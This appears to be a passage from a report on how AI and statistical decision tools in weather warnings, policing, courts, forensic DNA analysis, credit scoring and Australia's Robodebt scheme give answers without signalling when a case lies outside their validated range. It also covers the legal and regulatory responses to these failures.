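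A false alert on an emergency call may lead the dispatcher to ask a few extra questions, while a missed cardiac arrest can be fatal, so it makes sense to accept many false alerts. False warnings to evacuate a city are harder to accept because they are expensive and can make people less willing to leave next time, a form of alarm fatigue.

The simplest rule for weather warnings works like Chow's rule for referrals. If acting on a warning costs C and prevents a loss of L, an agency should act when the probability of the event is above C/L. Suppose opening cooling centres costs 1 unit and prevents 20 units of harm in extreme heat. The threshold is then 5%, so the agency should open them if at least three members of a 50-member ensemble predict extreme heat. If no member does, the estimated probability is 0, and an agency following the rule would not open the centres however cheap they were.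 An ensemble that completely misses the hottest days is therefore dangerous even for a cautious agency.

Poor calibration can also lead to the wrong decision. In 2022, heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied. If the same ratio applied to a forecast of 4%, the real risk would be about 6%, and an agency that opens cooling centres at 5% would wrongly keep them closed. The ratio for WeatherNext 2 was 0.97, so its probabilities needed almost no correction on average.

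Agencies also have to consider what happens when a forecast keeps changing. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate overall than the official ones, but they jumped around before settling on a path further east. The official forecast moved east gradually. The NHC accepts some loss of accuracy for this steadiness because officials can't order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again.

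## Criminal justice

Police use AI to identify people from their faces and, more recently, to look up information and draft reports. Courts and prisons use risk scores to help decide whom to release, and forensic laboratories use software to interpret DNA mixtures from several people. Many risk scores are simple points tables with no machine learning, but they share the other tools' weakness of producing an answer for almost everyone.

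### Face recognition without a threshold

In a typical face recognition search, police have a photo of an unknown suspect and a database of known people, such as holders of driving licences. The software compares the photo with every photo in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes two ways to use these scores. In an "investigation", the threshold for returning a candidate is zero, so the software returns the best candidates however low their scores are. In an "identification", the threshold is higher, so the software may return no candidates.

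Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and in 400 of them the suspect isn't in the database. With no threshold, all 400 return a wrong top candidate. Now suppose they set a threshold with a false-positive identification rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of searches for people outside the database return somebody. Only 4 of the 400 then return a wrong candidate, and the other 396 correctly return nobody.

A threshold also makes the software miss some people who are in the database, but very few when the photos are good. In July 2024 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of those people at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). At those rates, the 1,000 searches would miss about one of the 600 people in the database and return a wrong candidate for fewer than one of the other 400.

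Crime-scene images are often much worse. Biometric Update's *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images*, on a 2017 test, says that faces in video are often small, unevenly lit or turned away, and that algorithms compensated poorly. Side views are especially hard. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment*, an older paper by a vendor, gives a miss rate of 39% for its own algorithm on side views, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would mean missing 234 of the 600 people. Newer algorithms probably do better, but the figure shows why investigators with a bad image might prefer no threshold. If the software marked which candidates, if any, were above the threshold, investigators could keep the full list and still have a sign of whether the image was beyond its competence.

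The similarity score is a poor signal because each algorithm has its own scale. Slides by NIST's Grother compare two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored the pair at 0.41, a strong match, while a 2014 algorithm from another company scored it at 0.56, a failed match. To interpret a score, an investigator needs the false match rate, or how often photos of two different people would score at least as high. That rate was below 1 in 2 million for the first score and 1 in 500 for the second.

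A match found by searching a large database is weak evidence, even at a false match rate of 1 in 2 million. At that rate, a search of 10 million photos would match an average of five strangers. Another NIST report from 2019 found that many algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, so using one threshold for everyone can put some people at greater risk of a false match.

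### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on a charge of stealing watches from a shop. It was the first widely known wrongful arrest based on face recognition in the United States. A search using a dim still from the shop's camera had returned his old driving-licence photo, ninth on a list of 243 candidates. He spent about 30 hours in custody. A 2024 settlement bars Detroit police from arresting someone based on a face-recognition result alone, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one.

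In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car that turned out to be stolen, and investigators ran footage of the seller through face-recognition software. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that the software flagged Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away, as an "85 percent match". Time cards showed that Richardson was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 86 days in jail and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges. If the 85% was a similarity score, it was not the probability that Richardson was the seller.

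The only other investigative step that Reason identified was a photo lineup, which officers showed to the buyer and his brother. A lineup is weak confirmation after a false match. The software picks someone who looks like the suspect, and police then add photos of people who resemble that person rather than the suspect. The innocent candidate may therefore look more like the suspect than anyone else in the lineup. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, makes this argument in a lawsuit for Robert Dillon, a Florida man arrested in a separate case. According to the complaint, described in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, software listed Dillon as a possible match to grainy footage, and an officer treated this as a near-certain identification.

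A better threshold might not have helped Angela Lipps. A woman had used a fake identity card to steal from banks in North Dakota, and police ran the photo on the card through software from Clearview AI. It returned a photo of Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. According to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), a Hungarian report based on ABC News, police in Fargo wrongly believed the software had also analysed footage from the banks. Their chief later acknowledged that the person pictured on a fake card is not necessarily the person who used it. The match would therefore have been weak evidence even if the photo on the card was of Lipps.

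She was in jail from July to December 2025, when prosecutors dropped the charges. She claims in her lawsuit that Fargo police presented the match as a positive identification. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in*, she also claims that police in neighbouring West Fargo had seen the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If so, the two forces handled the same output differently, which supports Dietterich's point that software can be acceptable in one organisation and dangerous in another.

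Attack of the Fanboy quotes a policing researcher who knew of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States by September 2026. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* reports that most of the people wrongly identified have been Black. The total is probably too low, because officers sometimes deliberately leave AI out of their notes, according to an ACLU lawyer. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police run.

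Police usually have a written warning not to rely on a facial recognition match alone. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy*, for example, states that a result is only an investigative lead and not a positive identification. But the same warning applies to a sharp portrait with a very high score and a blurred still with a low one, so police cannot use it to tell which cases are beyond the system's competence.

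Courts may give the warning more force. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio proceed with a lawsuit against a detective over his arrest for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, in the judge's view, the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. The ruling does not decide whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

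### Risk scores for bail, sentencing and parole

A risk score estimates how likely someone is to miss a court date or commit another offence. Many American courts use risk scores from the Public Safety Assessment for bail decisions. To score the risk of missing court, the assessment adds 1 point for a pending charge, 1 for an earlier conviction, 2 for one missed hearing in the past two years or 4 for two or more, and 1 for an older missed hearing. A table converts the total, from 0 to 7, into a score from 1 to 6. A defendant with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one recent missed hearing has 4 points, which gives a score of 4.

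That score hides several kinds of uncertainty. Suppose 30 of 100 past defendants with a score of 4 missed a hearing. The estimated risk is 30%, but with so few people the group's true rate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 39%. Records on 1,000 people would narrow this to between 27% and 33%, but wouldn't show whether the group combines people with a 10% risk and people with a 50% risk whom the questions don't distinguish. The score can also be wrong because records are missing. If the court doesn't know about a defendant's earlier convictions in another country, they add no points, and he gets the same low score as someone with a clean record.

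Researchers disagree about how to describe the margin of error for an individual. Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that it is so wide that individual estimates are virtually meaningless. The statisticians Imrey and Dawid later replied that the calculations behind this claim were seriously mistaken. Even if they are right, a judge who sees only a score of 4 can't tell how much evidence supports it.

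Local validation checks a tool on people from the place where a court or prison uses it. It tests whether people with higher scores miss court or reoffend more often, and whether the rate at each score matches what the tool predicts. Validators should also run both tests separately for each large group. Suppose a county starts sending text reminders, and the share of defendants with a score of 4 who miss court falls from 30% to 15%. The tool may still rank defendants correctly, but a judge who relies on the old percentage will overestimate the risk. For bail, local validation is incomplete because it can't cover the people a court detained.

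In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and the service had known for years of concerns that they might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the service had broken its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate, because it had kept using the tools without investigating those concerns.

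The court objected that the service had not tried to find out whether the tools were accurate for Indigenous prisoners. It did not find that they were inaccurate, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. To keep using the tools, the service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and depending on the results it might have to stop using them for that group.

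In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence from a judge who saw his scores, and he objected that he couldn't examine how the program worked because the company kept its method secret. The court also required any report containing the scores to include written warnings to judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that nobody had validated the tool on people in Wisconsin, that some studies raised concerns about its treatment of minorities, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

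A judge can learn a good deal about the limits of COMPAS from those warnings, but they are the same for every defendant, so they don't show whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low. They also leave the judge to decide what to do about the missing validation. The Canadian approach is more useful because it makes the body using the tool investigate.

The main argument for these tools is that judges are also unreliable. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on bail decisions in New York City. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation, following the model's ranking could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges may have had reasons that were missing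 from the data, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

Results with tools that courts already use are less encouraging. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that showing a judge the Public Safety Assessment did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and that the tool alone did worse than the judge. A more complicated tool is not necessarily more accurate. Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time and that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did equally well. The New York study is good evidence that a model can help in principle, but a court still has to test its own tool with its own judges.

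### DNA-mixture software

DNA software comes closer to providing a useful competence signal. When a swab contains DNA from several people, their genetic markers overlap, and markers from anyone who left only a little DNA may be missing. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele consider many combinations of genetic profiles and calculate how well each explains the measurements. For a mixture of three people, they report the likelihood ratio:

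LR = P(measurements | suspect and two unknown people) / P(measurements | three unknown people)

A likelihood ratio of 10,000 means the measurements are 10,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed DNA than if he didn't. It doesn't mean the odds are 10,000 to 1 that he did. To get the odds that he did, a juror would have to multiply the ratio by the odds based on the other evidence. If the other evidence put the odds at 1 to 10,000, the result would be even odds. Even if he did contribute DNA, that doesn't prove he is guilty, because DNA can get onto an object innocently.

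If the sample contains little information about a suspect, the ratio should be close to 1, which favours neither side and signals a hard case. But this depends on the program's assumptions, including the number of contributors, which the analyst often has to estimate. The program can still produce a very large ratio when it is used outside its validated range.

In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology judged probabilistic genotyping, which uses software to interpret mixed DNA samples, reliable for mixtures of up to three people if the suspect's share was at least 20% of the DNA and the total amount was above the method's minimum. The developers of STRmix, one such program, and their colleagues responded in 2018 with results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. The likelihood ratios became less informative when there was less DNA or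 more contributors, as they should. These results support using the method on a wider range of mixtures, but in a 2021 draft review NIST still found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable it was.

Two programs can also give drastically different results for the same DNA evidence. In a federal case that Thompson described in 2023, STRmix found the measurements 24 times more probable if the suspect had *not* contributed DNA, while TrueAllele found them at least 1.2 million times more probable if he had. Nobody knew the true contributors, so the case can't show which program was closer to the truth. A jury that heard only one of the figures would not have known how heavily the result depended on the choice of program.

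In *People v. Hillary* (2016), prosecutors wanted to use the program STRmix's analysis of DNA from under the fingernail of a murdered 12-year-old boy. The state police laboratory had processed the sample but had not done its own validation of STRmix, so one of the program's creators had run the analysis. The New York judge excluded the results because the laboratory had not validated the program, and the defendant, Oral Hillary, was later acquitted of the murder. Background noise and the chance of losing a marker vary between laboratories, so tests elsewhere don't show that the program's settings suit a particular laboratory, just as tests on one mammography machine don't show that a system works on another.

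### Chatbots in police work

Nobody has defined a comparable range for the general-purpose chatbots that police have started to use. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police in England prepared a report on the risks of a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. A local safety group then barred Maccabi's supporters. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told Members of Parliament that the mistake came from a Google search, but he corrected himself in January 2026 and said it came from Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot.

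The invented match was only one of several errors in the force's case for the ban, so it may not have changed the decision. It was plausible because both clubs exist and English and Israeli teams meet in European competitions. Anyone could have found the error in a minute by checking a list of past matches, but nothing prompted them to check.

Errors in police reports written by AI can be obvious. In late 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings, and the software wrote in one draft that an officer had turned into a frog. The film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. An officer would notice that error at once, but might not notice if the software attributed a line from a television to a suspect. Checking the draft against the recording would catch this kind of mistake, but would take up some of the time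 the software saves.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

When an expert witness relies on AI, Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever calls the expert to show that the method is reliable and that the expert applied it reliably to the case. The rule may not cover a witness who only operated the software. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, testimony that no federal rule squarely prevents.

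Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the same reliability test to AI output that a party presents without an expert. The committee responsible for the evidence rules revised the proposal in May 2026 after public comments. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to show that the system is reliable, but would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in exceptional circumstances (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Courts would consider whether the training data represented the relevant population and whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, which is close to asking whether the case is within the validated range.

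The committee did not send the revised draft out for further comment. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association had argued that AI evidence presented without experts is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. Critics doubted that a rule was needed yet, or worried that it would be too broad and costly. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes fears that the original version could restrict routine evidence such as location data and would favour parties who can afford experts. Bellin's article proposes using the existing hearsay rule instead. The committee thinks that rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software.

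Experts who met the committee on 15 October struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reports that by early November officials were moving towards shelving the AI rules project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that the proposed rule was more than three years from taking effect.

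The rule also wouldn't apply to most of the decisions in this section. Rule 1101 exempts arrest warrants, bail hearings and sentencing from the federal evidence rules, except those on privilege. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Richardson, Lipps and Osorio before trial, so a rule about trial evidence would have come too late for them. The rule might deter some careless arrests if police knew that they couldn't use a match in court without validation. But a detective who expects a confession or a guilty plea has less reason to worry about what a trial judge would admit.

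## Financial decisions

When someone in the United States applies for a mortgage, the lender usually requests a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing. The report lists the applicant's accounts, how long they have been open, how much of the available credit is in use, and any missed payments. A scoring model turns these records into a single number. The lender considers this score along with factors such as income and other debts before approving or refusing the loan.

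A credit score is usually a rescaled logarithm of the odds of repayment. Suppose a score of 600 means odds of 15 to 1, and every 40 points doubles the odds. An applicant with a score of 640 then has odds of 30 to 1, or about a 3% risk of default. Default usually means falling three months behind on payments within two years. Like the 4% risk of sepsis in the first section, the score is the model's answer and doesn't show whether the case is within the model's competence.

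### Short credit histories

A credit score based on one card is less reliable than one based on a dozen accounts, but each is a single number with no margin of error. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the difference using credit reports for 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. A widely used score separated future defaulters from other borrowers with an AUROC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Among mortgage applicants, the AUROC was 7% lower for minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

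Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 variables from their credit reports, but this did not close the gap. Training a separate model for each group or weighting the groups equally made virtually no difference, and adding records of payday loans did not help. About half of the gap arose because disadvantaged applicants more often had short files, past defaults or only one type of loan. The rest was mostly among people who had never defaulted, perhaps because their incomes were less stable.

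If a lender knows how noisy a score is, it should move its estimate towards the average for all applicants, and further for a noisier score. With the score as its only information, the estimate is:

estimate = (h × score + h₀ × average) / (h + h₀)

Here h is 1 divided by the variance of the score's errors, and h₀ is 1 divided by the variance of applicants' true creditworthiness. Suppose true creditworthiness has an average of 660 and a standard deviation of 40 points, and the lender's cutoff is 700. Two applicants both score 740. The first has a long file, and the errors in such scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The second has a short file, for which the standard deviation is 44 points. The lender estimates their creditworthiness at 724 and 696, so it approves the first and refuses the second, although there is a 45% chance that the second's true creditworthiness is above the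 cutoff. If the lender took both scores at face value, it would approve both, but it would also approve more people with short files who later default.

The second score in this example is 2.2 times as noisy as the first, the ratio Blattner and Nelson estimated between the scores of minority and other mortgage applicants. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. Blattner and Nelson used a model of the mortgage market to calculate that equally precise scores would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from approving people whom a lender with perfect knowledge of their risk would have accepted. The effect on the gap between low-income and other applicants would be smaller.

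That estimate comes from a simulation, not from lenders that obtained better scores. The simulation assumes that lenders compete perfectly and know how noisy each group's scores are. It also relies mainly on refinancing, so noise may account for a different share of the gap among first-time home buyers.

Later evidence suggests that additional data can help. In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael compared a traditional lending model with an online lender's model that used other data as well as credit-bureau data. Applicants would have been more likely to be refused under the traditional model. Those who gained most from the newer model had low credit scores and short credit histories but a low risk of default. The study covers a single lender, so others might not get the same results.

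A lender can count an applicant's accounts before it decides, which gives it a rough indication of whether its model can judge the application reliably. It could ask applicants with few accounts for more information, such as proof of rent payments. Blattner and Nelson's simulation gives some support for this, because wrongful refusals rose more for disadvantaged applicants than for others when they removed all information except the credit score. But if the extra check delays the decision by weeks, it can create the disadvantage that Sargeant and colleagues warn about.

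### Borrowers the lender refused

Lenders can check a score only against the people they lent to, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Suppose a model predicts that 600 of 1,000 applicants will repay and 400 will default, and the lender follows it. Of the 600 borrowers, 570 repay, so the model's measured accuracy is 95%. Its accuracy across all 1,000 applicants would be 93% if 360 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, but 69% if only 120 would have, and the lender's records would be the same either way.

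The problem also limits comparisons between models. A new model might approve half of the 400 people whom the old one refused, but the lender does not know whether they would have repaid. The lender can compare the two models only on borrowers whom the old one accepted.

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that a model trained only on accepted applicants performs worse on the full range of people who apply. One reason is that past decisions may have depended on information missing from the data. Suppose loan officers accepted low-scoring applicants only if their jobs seemed secure, but did not record this. The low scorers in the data would then have repaid unusually often for their scores, so a model trained on them would underestimate the risk of lending to low scorers in general.

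One remedy is reject inference, which assigns a likely outcome to each refused applicant and adds these guessed outcomes to the training data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes a cautious version that labels only the applicants whose outcomes a simple model predicts with high confidence, and adds more assumed defaulters than assumed repayers. It uses logistic regression for the labels, partly because logistic regression can extrapolate beyond the range of the accepted applicants. But the blood-marker model earlier in this report also extrapolated with a logistic function, which is why it gave such confident predictions for readings unlike those in its training data. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when refusals depended on unrecorded information, reject inference relies entirely on expert judgement, and nobody can test whether it is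 appropriate.

How refused applicants repay their other debts is better evidence than a guess about how they would have repaid the loan. Blattner and Nelson checked whether refused mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another loan or credit card, which over 90% of the applicants in their data had. This method works poorly for people with no other credit, who also have the least reliable scores.

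The study also used a natural experiment. US regulators periodically examine how much banks lend in poorer areas, and banks lend more readily just before an examination. Dividing the extra defaults by the extra loans gives the default rate among the extra borrowers, which was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others. These rates measure the risk of lending to applicants near the cutoff, but not to those far below it.

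A more direct check is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If a lender approves 400 of them and 120 default, it can estimate a default rate of 30% for the whole refused group, give or take about 4.5 percentage points. If each default costs $2,000, the test costs $240,000, less whatever the lender earns from the other 280 loans. A lender may be able to afford this for small loans but not for mortgages, and the test would leave some borrowers with debts they can't pay. Capping the size of the loans would limit both the lender's losses and the borrowers' debts. Courts face the same problem with bail, because they can see whether a defendant returns only if they release him.

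### When conditions change

Even a score that is accurate for every kind of applicant can become unreliable when the economy changes. The Bank of England surveyed banks in August 2020, and around 35% said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The survey covered 32 banks (Central Banking, *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*), so about 11 reported a decline. Traditional models also needed recalibrating, so the problem was not specific to machine learning. The survey did not measure how large the declines were or how many loan decisions they affected.

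Bholat and colleagues attribute the decline to large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, where lenders let borrowers pause or reduce payments. Unemployment can make a formerly safe borrower risky before any missed payment appears in the credit report. Forbearance can also distort the outcome the model is trained to predict. If a borrower has lost her job but has permission to skip payments, her record may look the same as that of someone who can afford to pay. A model trained on such records could underestimate the risk that job loss poses.

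The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* calls for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off tests. Such monitoring is harder for loans than for weather forecasts. If a model predicts default over two years, the bank has to wait two years before it can fully compare predictions with outcomes. In the meantime it can watch for early missed payments and changes in who is applying, but neither shows directly how many of the new borrowers will default.

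Bholat and colleagues also found that small banks had increased their use of models from outside suppliers, and warned that many banks could come to depend on the same one. If one bank then wrongly refuses someone, the next may make the same mistake, so applying elsewhere would no longer provide a second opinion.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple rule, not machine learning, and applied it to people outside the rule's valid range. The government wanted to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The scheme compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights.

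Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, even for the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (invented figures). With an income of A$1,000 she would be entitled to only A$100, so averaging produces an apparent overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

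Averaging works for people who earn about the same amount all year. An expert report to the Royal Commission, which its author describes in The Conversation, found that many people on benefits were unlikely to have such steady earnings, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with an average calculated from their annual income. A mismatch gave the government a possible sign that a case was beyond the scheme's competence, because either the person had underreported her income or her earnings were uneven and the average did not apply. Payslips or bank records could show which, but the government could base a debt on the mismatch alone.

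Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). It also reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

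In July 2023 the Royal Commission found that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to a statement by Australia's prime minister, Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable", but she was more surprised by the many other ways in which the scheme had failed the public. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept using averaged income as the only basis for debts for almost three more years. The errors were therefore no longer hidden, and flagging individual cases would have achieved little unless officials were willing to act on the flags.

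### How bank supervisors treat model limits

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main American guidance on models in banks for the next 15 years. They asked banks to validate their models, understand their limits and let independent experts challenge them. The agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps those principles but is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it engages in unsafe practices or breaks the law. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

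The new guidance includes several practices that would help a bank define a model's validated range. Developers should start with a clear statement of the model's purpose, and a bank that wants to use it for something else should consider further analysis. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank that can't wait should tell the people involved about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. Banks should also keep checking whether changes in customers or markets have made the model less accurate. These practices apply to the model as a whole, so a bank could follow all of them and still give its loan officers no sign that a particular applicant's score is unreliable.

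The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as new and rapidly changing. It also excludes simple arithmetic, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging even if a bank had used it.

In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap for generative AI. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announces a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI. The framework adds no new requirements, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, but it covers matters such as human approval for important decisions and procedures for suspending a system and reversing any harm it causes.

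One risk framework ranks AI uses by their consequences instead of their technical sophistication. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's examples place real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting, the assessment of loan applications, in the second. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may rank as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Such a ranking could subject a rule like the one in Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, to closer scrutiny than a definition based on statistical theory would.

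Under the framework, testing a system once may not be enough. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that a system's behaviour can change when its supplier updates the model or somebody edits its instructions. A bank that uses a supplier's language model therefore has to watch for changes in the model as well as changes in its customers, such as those in 2020.

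Britain's approach is broader in some respects. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied principles for managing model risk (SS1/23) that do not exclude generative AI. It also asks banks to consider similar controls for rule-based calculations that strongly affect business decisions. Banks should assess themselves against the principles and plan how to fix any shortcomings. However, the principles apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

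In October 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), American regulators were also asking banks what limits they place on AI agents and how they would shut the agents down. The Bank of England was pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from serious disruption. This work could limit the damage from a cyberattack or a runaway agent, but it does little to help an applicant with an unreliable score.

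### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to a lender's specific reasons for refusing them credit. Under the regulation that implements it, the lender cannot just say that the applicant did not reach the required score, but must identify the main factors, such as a short credit history or high card balances. According to Legal 500, the OCC's framework therefore covers whether a bank can trace an AI output to a rationale good enough for such a notice.

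Suppose an applicant's score is 30 points below the cutoff. Compared with a typical successful applicant, he loses 50 points for a short credit history and gains 20 for low card balances. The lender can correctly give his short history as the main reason for rejecting him. This helps him find mistakes in his file and see what he might change, but it does not show whether the score was a good estimate of his risk.

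A short credit history can lower an applicant's score, because past borrowers with short histories defaulted more often, and it can also make the score less accurate. The refusal letter covers only the first effect. An applicant who has just moved from a country where he repaid a mortgage for 15 years may get the same letter as someone who has never borrowed. The stated reason is true in both cases, but only his file is missing evidence that could reverse the decision. With a competence signal, the loan officer would know before refusing him that the score is unreliable in his case and that foreign records might help.

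A 2023 European Union directive on consumer credit lets people request an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. The SCHUFA ruling, covered in the next section, extends EU protections against automated decisions to some credit scores. Applicants can use a review to supply missing evidence, but they have to ask for one, and a reviewer who sees only the same score may repeat the decision. The duty to give reasons also does little to help people whom a lender wrongly approves. A borrower who can't afford her new loan gets no letter explaining the score and may discover the error only when she misses a payment.

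## Who answers for an error nobody was warned of

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person could have known it was likely and could have acted differently. When a system fails without warning, its user lacks that knowledge. A nurse whose sepsis alarm fails to sound could examine the patient more closely, but she has no more reason to do so than for anyone else on the ward. She is still formally in charge of the decision, because the hospital treats the software's output as advice.

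Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the usual way of dividing responsibility between maker and operator fails for learning machines. Usually, the maker answers for the result if a machine doesn't behave as its manual says it will in normal use. If it does, the operator answers, because the manual gave her the knowledge to control it. But no manual can describe everything a learning system will do. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung-cancer cells in biopsy images in places without a senior pathologist. If it wrongly reports cancer in a healthy patient, the programmer has done his best and nobody there can check the result. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame anyone, and that society can't realistically give up such machines.

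Matthias's argument works best for single cases. Nobody at the company could have predicted that the system would misread this patient's slide. Some of his examples, such as a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building, keep learning while people use them. Many medical and credit models, however, stay the same between updates, so a buyer can test them. A test gives only an average, but that is enough to judge the decision to buy. A hospital that knows its alarm catches a third of sepsis cases can't tell which patients the alarm will miss, but it knows there will be many. Matthias dismisses averages in a footnote because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors, though he allows that a seller might be responsible for failing to advertise a machine's dangers.

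### Blame, explanation and prevention

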